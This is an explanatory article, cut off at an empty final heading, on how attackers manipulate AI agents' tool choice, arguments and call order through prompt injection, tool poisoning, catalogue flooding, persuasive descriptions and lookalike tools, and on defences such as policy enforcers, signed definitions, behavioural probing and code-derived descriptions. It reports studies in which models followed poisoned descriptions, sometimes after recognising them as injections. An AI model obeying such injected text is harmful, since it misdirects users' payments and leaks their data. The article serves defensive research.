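# Checking which tools AI agents call, with what parameters and in what order, as a defence against manipulation

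## What does an AI agent do when it calls a tool, and where can an attacker interfere?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) connected to a set of tools. A tool is a software function that, for example, searches an inbox, reads a file or makes a bank transfer. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a tool call, a request to run a named function with given values. The program around the model, called the harness, then runs the function and returns the result. Commercial assistants already use tools to manage accounts, organise meetings and plan travel, so a wrong tool call can do a user far more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat.

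Some wrong calls are mistakes by the model, and others are caused by an attacker, who may influence which tool the agent picks, what values it passes or the order of its calls. One defence leaves the model unchanged and puts separate software between the model and its tools. This software inspects each proposed call and lets it run only if it fits a set of rules.

### One request, from start to finish

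A user might tell a banking assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Sapien* to introduce a Google-built system for constraining agents. The request doesn't give the recipient's name or the amount, so the agent has to find both while it works.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and an entry for each available tool. Each entry has a name, a tool description covering what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters with their types and permitted values. A parameter is a named slot, and an argument is the value the agent puts in it. For example, a payment tool called `send_money` might have the parameters "recipient" and "amount".

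Many of these entries come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard by which outside servers offer tools to agents. In July, the project reported that developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a list of tools from each server, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. To run a tool, the harness sends a second kind of message with the tool's name and arguments. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled": the model may find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call.

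An agent with hundreds of tools may not show the model every tool's entry. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, describe a two-step alternative. A retriever converts the request *q* and each tool's entry *d* into lists of numbers, *f*(*q*) and *g*(*d*), computes their similarity, Sim(*f*(*q*), *g*(*d*)), and keeps the *k* tools with the highest scores. The model then reads only those *k* entries and names one tool. Other agents have no retriever. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, loaded every tool from the servers a task needed, and noted that mainstream agent frameworks did the same.

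For the refund, the model first writes a call to `list_transactions`. The harness runs it and adds the returned records to the context. The model reads the updated context and writes a call to `send_money` with a recipient and an amount taken from one of the records. The harness runs this call and adds the bank's confirmation to the context, then the model reports to the user and stops. If the bank had rejected the call because the amount was badly formed, the harness would normally have passed the error back so that the model could try again.

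An attacker can aim at three decisions in this short run:

- **The tool.** The model might pick a lookalike payment tool instead of the bank's own.
- **The arguments.** The model might pick the right tool and fill in the attacker's account number, or ten times the amount.
- **The order.** The model might pay before it has read any transactions, so that the amount is an invention, or read the whole payment history and then pass it to an email tool.

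Checking only the choice of tool, the parameters or the order of calls leaves the other two unchecked. Tiffany and colleagues point out that if the rules permit only `list_transactions` and `send_money`, the agent can still send any amount to any account. The order is hard to inspect in advance because no program contains it. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), who scanned some 10,000 MCP servers for security flaws, stress that the tools do not call one another in their source code. The model or the user links them at run time.

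### Why text in the context can steer the model

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the transaction records as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The harness labels each part of the sequence with a role, such as "user" or "tool output", but those labels are also just tokens.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns that comparing the two is misleading, because a language model has no separation between instructions and data to enforce and only ever predicts the next token. In SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with queries that mark a supplied value as data, so that the database engine can never execute it. David C calls the language model an "inherently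 confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where the model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, where the text arrives in the user's own input, from indirect injection, where it sits in material that a tool fetches. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description. Descriptions enter the context at the start, so a poisoned one can influence the model before any tool runs, and even if the agent never calls the tool it describes.

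Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, a whole conversation labelled as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning overrode that label, and the classifier gave them an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

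Better training can lower such figures, but probably cannot guarantee safety. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The proof applies only to that design, which today's transformers use, and does not establish how often attacks must succeed. The practical conclusion for agent designers is similar to that of *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which considers role labels and delimiters useful but not a hard security boundary.

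### Who the attacker is

Experiments on tool calls assume different attackers, and a defence against one of them may do nothing against another.

An attacker can publish a malicious tool on an open platform and wait for agents to load it. The attacker writes the tool's name and description, and may also control the code that runs when an agent calls it. In the version that Shi and colleagues study, the attacker cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the users' actual requests, and cannot send test queries to the agent. The wording of a description can still bias which tool the model selects. Approving a tool at installation is not enough protection, because a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can change the description after the agent has accepted it. Servers may also attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data. In a March post, the MCP maintainers (2026) acknowledge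 that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

An attacker who has no tool in the agent's list can still write content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. In the refund example, the attacker could send the user a few pennies, because the sender of a payment can usually write its reference line, and `list_transactions` will put that line into the context. This attacker cannot edit the user's request, the tool descriptions or the harness. Debenedetti and colleagues also considered attackers who know the user's name or which model the agent runs on, and found that this helped only a little.

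A dishonest user attacks by making requests. Zha and colleagues assume an honest server and a remote user without special privileges, who can prompt the agent or call its tools in the normal way and can read any public code. This user cannot alter the server's code or install programs, and can reach the operating system's command line only if a tool gives access to it. In a shop's version of the refund example, the dishonest user would be a customer asking for the return of a payment that the shop never received. A defence that works out the permitted calls from the user's request does not help in this case, because the request itself is malicious. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. They assume that the request comes from the real user, and do not judge whether it is benign.

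They also make the harsher assumption that an injection has already worked on the model, instead of asking whether a given one does. A hijacked agent, in this sense, proposes whatever tool calls the attacker wants. It still cannot run them, because the harness does that.

### A check that does not depend on the model

An enforcer is software outside the model that checks each proposed call against a set of rules, called the policy, before the harness runs it. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor and usually trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every action, and nothing under its control may be able to bypass it or tamper with it. It should also be simple enough for people to verify.

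Complete mediation is a strict requirement for agents. An enforcer that guards `send_money` protects little if the agent also has a general programming tool that can reach the bank by another route. For this reason, in one set of experiments, Tiffany and colleagues disabled a tool that ran arbitrary Python code, although a few tasks would otherwise have used it.

Suppose the refund policy is set before the agent reads any transactions. It requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then allows a payment only to someone who sent money in the past week, for the amount they sent. If an injected reference line leads the model to propose a payment to a stranger's account, the enforcer finds that the account is not among the past week's senders and blocks the call. The injected text may have changed the model's output completely, but the attacker cannot use it to change this check, because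 the enforcer only compares values and does not interpret the text as language.

The details of the policy matter a great deal. The attacker who sent a few pennies really is one of last week's senders. If the rule checks the recipient and the amount separately, that attacker can collect a sum that somebody else sent. If it checks them as a pair, the attacker can at most get the pennies back. (The user may still have meant another person.)

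Such a check has other limits. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, which excludes much of what a malicious supplier could do. For example, if the code behind `send_money` secretly pays someone else, the enforcer will approve a call that looks correct. An enforcer also cannot make the agent finish its work, because an injection that persuades the model to give up produces no forbidden call. Even so, both David C and the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise developers to base their safety guarantees on deterministic controls like this one rather than on the model's resistance.

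MCP does not supply the enforcer. Its specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but according to Zha and colleagues the protocol leaves most enforcement to the individual server, and a server that checks each of its tools separately can still permit a harmful combination. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the name of the tool travels in a header of each web request, so a gateway between agent and server can authorise calls by tool name without opening the message. Most arguments, however, remain in the body of the message. The same version abolished sessions, so nothing in the protocol links one call to the next. This does not affect a stateless policy, which judges each call alone. A stateful policy, such as the refund rule, also uses earlier calls and their results, so its enforcer has to keep a record of them.

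### How researchers measure protection

The experiments repeatedly measure attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The two need to be read together, because an enforcer that refused every call would bring both to zero. A weak model can also have a low attack success rate because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's, and in their 2024 tests Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They therefore report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

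The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and hides injections where untrusted text would naturally appear. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900 pairings. Ordinary code scores each run by checking the final state of the environment, for instance whether money has moved, so an injection cannot influence the scoring.

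The tasks in Toolathlon, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, are longer, with about 20 rounds of tool calls each. There are 108 tasks, across 32 applications and 604 tools. The benchmark contains no attacks, but Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks for it, aimed at the tools and data each task already uses.

In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent serves simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks) under a written company policy. The tools enforce some of the rules and leave others to the model. A script compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent can pass after skipping a confirmation that the policy requires. The successor, τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026) corrects some of the older tasks.

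Security figures from these environments are not all measured the same way. An attack success rate usually comes from planting an injection, running the agent and counting successes, so it reflects both the enforcer's protection and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume the agent is already hijacked and check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They replay known attacks, have another model search for a sequence that works, and judge the remaining cases manually. An agent whose model resists most injections could score well on the first measure even if its policy fails the second.

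## How can an attacker change which tool an agent picks?

For the refund, the agent should call the bank's own `send_money`. An attacker with a rival tool in the catalogue wants the agent to call that tool instead, because the agent then passes the payee and the amount to the attacker's code. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) points out that the agent generally sees only the message a tool returns, so it can't tell what else the tool's code has done.

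An attacker can interfere with the choice in three ways. They can write a description that the model tends to favour (biased choice), put a command to the model in a description (commanded choice), or copy a trusted tool so closely that the model can't tell the two apart (mistaken identity). A check that stops one of these may have no effect on the others. All three require the model to see the attacker's entry first.

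### Getting onto the shortlist

In the two-step selection described earlier, a retriever shortlists *k* entries and the model picks one of them. If *D* is the set of all tool entries, *q* the request, *E* the model and *t* the tool it names, the two steps are:

*Dₖ*(*q*) = the *k* entries in *D* with the highest Sim(*f*(*q*), *g*(*d*))

*t* = *E*(*q*, *Dₖ*(*q*))

A malicious tool therefore has to meet two conditions. Its entry must resemble the request closely enough to be among the *k*, and the model must then prefer it to everything else on the shortlist. Its overall chance of success is the product of the two:

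P(chosen) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen, given that it is shortlisted)

Shi and colleagues built the ToolHijacker attack to meet both conditions. They tested it on two public tool collections, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650 tools after cleaning). For each collection they picked seven tasks and prepared 100 phrasings of every task. They added one malicious entry per task, written without access to the agent under attack. They tested eight models, with a shortlist of five tools.

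Without the attack, the models chose a suitable tool in 87% to 100% of cases. The more successful of two versions of the attack made GPT-4o choose the malicious tool in 96.43% of cases on MetaTool and 85.14% on ToolBench. Claude 3 Haiku was the least affected model overall, but its lowest rate was still 70%. In a smaller test on one task, the malicious entry reached the shortlist every time with each of four different retrievers.

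The tool description has two parts, one written for the retriever and one for the model, which were also tested separately. With only the retriever text, the tool was always shortlisted, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time. With only the model text, the tool was shortlisted in 65% of cases and GPT-4o chose it in 63%, or nearly every time it was shortlisted. Older injections that directly order the model to select a tool succeeded in at most about 32% of cases, mainly because the retriever seldom returned them.

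None of the defences that Shi and colleagues tried worked well. They tested two models with special training to ignore instructions inside data (StruQ and SecAlign), and these still chose the malicious tool in 87% to 99.7% of cases. Known-answer detection, which checks whether a model can still follow a test instruction when the suspect text comes after it, missed every malicious entry. Perplexity detection, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, missed most of them. It worked best when the researchers measured perplexity over short stretches of text, but even then it caught at most three of the seven malicious entries in any setting, and in one setting none. (With so few entries, these detection rates are rough.)

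The detectors probably miss these descriptions because the text contains no out-of-place instructions. Each one describes a plausible tool for the task, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions has little to find. The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact success rates may not carry over to current ones, but this problem with the detectors doesn't depend on the model's age.

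### Crowding out the right tool

ToolHijacker leaves the legitimate tools on the shortlist and competes with them. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes many lookalike tools to fill the whole shortlist. If at least *k* of the attacker's entries are more similar to the request than the best legitimate entry is, the attacker gets all *k* places. The model can't choose the bank's tool because that tool isn't in its input.

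They tested this on a version of ToolBench with 11,759 tools and a shortlist of five. On average, the attack added 145 tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue. For requests the attacker had not seen, the lookalikes filled the whole shortlist 91% of the time, and the agent called one of them about 95% of the time. The results were almost the same for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, as expected when the model can choose only from lookalikes.

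A smaller flood of five tools filled the shortlist for only 31% of requests, but the agent still chose one of the attacker's tools 64% of the time, because even a partly filled shortlist improves the attacker's odds. A longer shortlist gives some protection. When the attacker had planned for five places and the agent used ten, the attacker filled the shortlist for 52% of requests instead of 82%, and the attacker's share of choices fell from 92% to 80%.

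Jawad and Brunel then tried six defences against an attacker who floods the catalogue with 100 tools. Without any defence, the agent chose one of the attacker's tools 84.8% of the time. A commercial-style filter for prompt injection didn't change this. Removing near-duplicates barely helped (83.6%), because the lookalikes differed enough from one another, and neither did combining keyword search with the similarity score (84.2%). Reranking for variety lowered the attacker's share to 74.6%, and ranking by the supplier's reputation lowered it to 68.8%. The most effective defence was to allow each publisher at most two tools on any shortlist, which kept the attacker from controlling the whole shortlist and cut their share to 41.4%. An attacker can get around this limit by opening several accounts, so it depends on publisher accounts being hard to fake.

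This attack needs an open catalogue where anyone can publish. The catalogue of a company that vets its own tools would be much harder to flood, and an agent that loads every tool into the context, as in the Toolathlon benchmark, has no shortlist to fill. Those agents still have to choose among the entries they read, and that step has other weaknesses.

### Biased choice

A supplier can get agents to call its tool more often by putting ordinary sales language in the tool's description, without any hidden instruction. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took test cases in which one tool was enough to answer the user. They added a second tool that worked identically but had an edited description, and ran each case with the two tools listed in both orders, 516 cases in all. The edits included claims that the tool was the most effective one or that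 its developers actively maintained it, names of well-known companies, user numbers and usage examples.

When the researchers combined several of these edits, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the ratio was about 11 to 1. Adding just one sentence, which claimed that the tool was best and deserved priority, produced a ratio above 7 to 1 in both models.

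Faghih and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, BitAgent, Hammer 2.1, ToolACE-2, watt-tool and xLAM-2). Averaged over all ten, the tool with the combined edits was used 56.3% of the time and the original 18.3%, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1, well below the earlier elevenfold figure. The single assertive sentence had a larger effect, with 81.8% for the edited tool and 7.3% for the original. With o4-mini, it reduced use of the original tool to zero.

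These edits hardly changed how often the models completed the request correctly, because both tools worked. A developer who monitors only that rate would therefore not notice almost all the traffic moving to one supplier.

Newer models show the same tendency. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each chose between two tools. Adding four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 43 percentage points in the mini model and 44 in the nano. The praise contained no checkable claims, and a script confirmed that it had no numbers or words about capabilities. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool only about as much as one superlative.

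The effect of praise depended on what made the tool unfit for the task. Neither model picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the problem was a numerical limit, such as a maximum file size that was too small, praise raised how often the nano model picked the unfit tool from 16% to 51%, and how often the mini model did from 0% to 21%. In the refund example, the unfit tool might be a highly praised payment tool whose transfer limit is below the amount owed.

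A tool's position in the list mattered more than praise in some tests. With two identical listings, the first one's share was about 72 percentage points higher in both GPT-5.4 models. But in earlier exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. Sales language also affected that model less than the others, and it was the only one of five to respond noticeably to a warning that some tools were commercial partners. A "Sponsored" label had a larger effect than the warning, reducing the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models.

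Wang also moved the tools' limits from prose into structured fields and removed the sales text. On tasks with a numeric limit, this raised the nano model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. The change is sensible for honest suppliers who advertise too much, but it would not stop a dishonest supplier from entering a false limit.

Models can favour some tools over others even when nobody is manipulating them. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that, among equivalent tools, the strongest predictor of which one a model selected was how similar its description was to the request. A description written to make the retriever return a tool may therefore also make the model more likely to select it. Further training on material about one tool also made the model choose it more often, though never for a dominant share of selections.

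A biased choice is hard to defend against because it breaks no obvious rule. The description may be true, the tool may work, and the user may not mind which tool the agent uses. A check on this kind of manipulation has to limit how far a description can shift the agent's choice, for instance with a certified bound on how often the agent can pick an attacker's tool.

### Commanded choice

In tool poisoning, the description of an attacker's tool can make the agent misuse a different tool. Suppose the user of the banking assistant has also installed the attacker's currency converter, whose description contains a false rule about what the agent must do before any payment. When the user asks for the refund, the model reads this rule along with every other tool description and follows it, calling a legitimate file-reading tool to fetch private data without ever running the converter.

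*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models obey such rules. The researchers used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 malicious cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned tool description. An attack counted as successful only if the model proposed the harmful action through one of the server's legitimate tools. The success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings and was highest, at 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused explicitly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time.

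The success rate depended on what the poisoned tool's description tried to do. Descriptions that gave the model a rule to apply in the background while it worked on another request diverted it to the wrong tool in 26.7% of cases. The success rate was 36.7% when the user asked for the function that the poisoned tool advertised, and 46.7% when the description altered the arguments of an otherwise correct call. The 36.5% average probably understates the danger, because in 18.9% of the failed attacks the model called the poisoned tool. The scoring counted these calls as failures because they are easier to notice, but the user would still have run an attacker's code.

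Reasoning before acting made some models more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Qwen3-32B followed the poisoned description in 58.5% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 23.7% with it off. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible because they follow instructions better.

That conclusion needs updating for 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build a harness. Most scenarios used the tool description, and others used schemas, tool results or later changes to a tool. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 also had a low rate, 1.5%, and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description.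 Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tool calls. In 65% of the successful attacks, the evidence of success was that the agent had issued a call to the attacker's tool. In another 23%, the agent had contacted the attacker's web address, and in the remaining 12%, a planted secret had arrived there. Theft was therefore confirmed in roughly 3% of all runs. A "success" in such studies can mean anything from a proposed call to a completed theft, though successes without confirmed theft may still be harmful.

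The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and an inspection of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Most of the resistance came from the models. A developer who switches to a cheaper model can therefore lose most of the protection without changing any security setting.

Even the lowest rates come from fixed attacks, which a determined attacker could improve on. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to raise the success rate of background rules against GPT-3.5-turbo to 84.2%, from 48.2% with the handwritten MCPTox cases. Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of test cases. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned descriptions, reports rates above 82% for most of the models it covers. When Wang and colleagues moved injections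 designed for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked, so a defence that performs well against one type of injection has not necessarily been tested against the other.

A list of permitted tools gives little protection here, because the tool that does the damage is on the list. The defender must either screen tool descriptions to keep the false rule from reaching the model, or use an enforcer to check the arguments and order of the calls the model makes after reading it.

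### Mistaken identity

An attacker can also offer a tool that looks the same as the bank's. The supplier writes all the information the model receives about a tool, and none of it proves who the supplier is. MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not between servers, so two servers can both offer a tool named `send_money`.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, use the term provider misbinding for the resulting error, in which a request meant for one supplier goes to another. They set up a legitimate server with a tool that fetches and stores a dataset, and an attacker's server with a single competing tool. The competing tool had either the same name as the legitimate one or an unrelated name. Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a reworded version that claimed official approval, and its schema either accepted the same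 arguments or did not. They ran each of five models 50 times on each of the twelve combinations, using ten phrasings of the request five times each.

The table gives the results for six of the combinations. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the percentage in which it asked the user or declined to decide. In the remaining trials, the model chose the legitimate tool.

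| What matched the legitimate tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Name and description | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 22 |
| Name and schema | 12 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 60 / 22 | 0 / 22 |
| Description and schema | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name, description and schema | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 | 6 / 94 |
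| Schema, plus a claim of official approval | 4 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 42 / 56 | 0 / 22 |

Copying only a tool's name did almost no harm. Copying the schema made the largest difference. When the name and description already matched, also copying the schema raised the average rate of wrong choices from 0% to 78%. With all three copied, three models chose the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the phrasings stressed the trusted destination or the intended supplier.

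A model that guessed between two identical entries would pick the wrong one about half the time. A steady 100% suggests that something else determined the choice, perhaps the order of the list or how the client handled duplicate names. The exact rates may therefore be specific to this set-up, which also involved only one task. The underlying problem is more general, because the model cannot tell which entry is right when every visible field matches.

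A careful model can at most ask the user which tool to use, as Claude Sonnet 5 usually did. Asking avoids a silent mistake, but the user can answer correctly only if the client shows who supplies each tool. Claude's rate of wrong choices also rose from 6% to 16% when the attacker offered ten matching tools instead of one.

Rejecting duplicate tool names is a partial remedy. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, does this for ordinary engineering reasons. Attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for most of the other frameworks. But an attacker can sometimes succeed with a completely different name, as the last row of the table shows.

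Checks on arguments don't catch this error either. If the agent calls the attacker's `send_money` with the right recipient and amount, the call satisfies the refund policy. The enforcer also has to check which supplier will receive the call. This requires an identity that the supplier can't just type into a description, such as a cryptographic signature.

The tool's identity also has to stay the same throughout the task. WebMCP lets web pages offer tools to an agent, and *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks that remove a tool while the agent is working and register a different one in its place. A client that verified the supplier only at the start would then send the payment to a tool it had never checked.

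## How can an agent's choice of tool be checked?

A model that reads two identical entries for `send_money` can't tell which one belongs to the bank, but the client, the part of the harness that connects to tool servers, can find out before the model reads them. The client can also replace the suppliers' descriptions with more trustworthy ones and hide tools the current request doesn't need. The order of these checks matters because the later ones often rely on the earlier ones.

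### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that lets a client verify who wrote a tool's definition. The tool's supplier creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and gives clients the public key, for example through a trusted registry. The supplier then signs the whole definition, including the tool's name, description, schema, version number and required permissions.

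When a client receives a definition, it takes four steps:

1. It checks the signature with the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user last approved, if there is one.
3. It asks the user for approval if the tool is new, if the version number has gone up, or if the text has changed under the same version number.
4. It stores the approved version, its permissions and a hash of the definition (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does).

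A valid signature proves that someone with the private key published exactly this definition, but not that the description is true or the tool is harmless. An attacker can also sign a lookalike tool with their own key, so the client must know which key belongs to the bank. It can then catch provider misbinding, because a copied entry fails the signature check however closely it matches the original.

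The third step is meant to stop a "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool after the user has approved it. It works only if the supplier also changes the tool's definition. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the supplier of a wallpaper tool alters the code on its server so that the tool also uploads the user's financial documents. The supplier leaves the definition and version number alone, so the old signature remains valid. As a partial remedy, they suggest adding a hash of the tool's interface contract, the formal specification of its requests and responses. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing that contract, so the hash would probably miss this attack.

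Bhatt and colleagues published working code but no measurements, so it is unclear how often users would spot a harmful change when asked to approve it. People who see a prompt after every small edit may stop reading them. The procedure also leaves each client to decide what to do with an older version of a tool's definition. Refusing it is safer, since an attacker could otherwise resend a genuine old definition with a known weakness.

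### Testing whether the tool still behaves the same

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, identify a tool by what it returns. When the client first admits a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs that fit its schema and stores the responses as a reference. Before a later use, it draws a secret random sample of *m* inputs and sends them to every candidate. It removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, and computes each candidate's average distance from the reference:

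*d*(*t*) = (1/*m*) × Σ distance(response of *t* to *xᵢ*, stored response to *xᵢ*)

Each distance lies between 0 (identical) and 1. ProbeID chooses the candidate with the smallest average distance. It abstains if that candidate is too far from the reference, or if the runner-up is almost as close.

The number of test inputs needed depends mainly on how differently the wrong tools behave. Let γ be the smallest gap in expected distance between the right tool and a wrong one, *N* the number of candidates and δ the acceptable probability of error. If the right tool is among the candidates and the inputs are independent random draws, the nearest candidate is the right one with probability of at least 1 − δ when

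*m* > (2/γ²) × ln(2*N*/δ)

With γ = 0.5, ten candidates and a 5% risk of error, 48 inputs are enough. With 100 candidates, 67 are enough, so adding lookalikes to the catalogue barely weakens this check, although the client has to send the inputs to every candidate. A lookalike that seldom misbehaves is a much bigger problem, because if γ falls to 0.05, ten candidates require about 4,800 inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on stored responses from real tools, adding eight lookalikes that had the right tool's description but behaved differently. ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6% of cases. Methods that relied on descriptions did little better than chance (one in nine). Comparing hashes of the definitions didn't help either, because only the behaviour had changed.

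The researchers then gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with altered versions. Without ProbeID, the altered tools returned wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could verify, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, they returned wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting nine tasks. The benchmark's scoring counted every task as a success both with and without ProbeID.

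All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. In a separate test, a change that affected one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 tools, even with the full set of test inputs. A malicious tool that misbehaves only rarely therefore has a good chance of passing the check, and so does one that gives correct answers while secretly copying the user's data.

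Payment tools are particularly unsuited to test calls, because calling `send_money` would move real money. Chen and colleagues limit test calls to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions have no outside effect. A bank could provide a sandbox, but a dishonest supplier could make its tool behave well only in the sandbox.

Legitimate tools also change their responses. Over eleven weeks, seven of 59 real tools did so without changing their version numbers. Three were weather tools with new content, and three others changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstall. None of the seven showed evidence of malice. A client that uses ProbeID will therefore sometimes refuse a legitimate tool, and someone then has to inspect the change and record a new reference.

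### Descriptions written from the code

A signature only confirms who wrote a tool's description, and a tool that behaves consistently will pass ProbeID, so both checks can miss a description that was biased or poisoned from the start. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the supplier's description and generates a new one from the tool's source code.

TRUSTDESC starts at the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and traces every function that this one can call, directly or indirectly. A language model then removes the branches that the tool can never reach. For example, one tool for finding research papers shares code with a year filter that it never uses, and a description based on the whole file might wrongly include that filter.

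An attacker can also put persuasive text in the remaining code, so TRUSTDESC deletes all comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best" from them. A model then writes the new description from this code. Finally, an agent runs small tasks to test the description's claims, and TRUSTDESC drops any that fail. One draft included the claim that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the text.

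The generated descriptions were at least as useful as the originals. In 208 tasks covering 52 tools, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the suppliers' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, an average across the four models that wrote them. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a description took 26 seconds and cost about 1.3 US cents. The researchers also compared by hand the old and new descriptions of seven published examples of poisoned or biased tools. They found none of the harmful wording in the new descriptions, but did not run the attacks.

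Ye and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by having a model rename the functions and variables of 12 tools over 15 rounds, using feedback on how often an agent chose each renamed tool over the original. If the two tools were equally good, an unbiased agent would choose the renamed one about half the time. The renamed tools' share varied between 44.7% and 67.4% with no upward trend, which the researchers interpret as resilience.

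That reading is somewhat generous, because a real attacker would publish the version from the best round, not the average one. The lack of a trend does suggest that the attacker's model was not learning from the feedback. A share of 67.4% is 17 points above an even split, though with only 12 tools some of that may be chance. That is still a much smaller advantage than the ToolHijacker attack achieved with full control of the description, but the two experiments are not directly comparable.

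The method needs the source code and assumes it is not malicious, so Ye and colleagues exclude closed-source and remote tools. They had to drop eight of the 20 servers they randomly sampled for their tests because those servers were remote or required a paid account. A bank's payment tool would very likely have to be excluded too.

### Admission with restrictions

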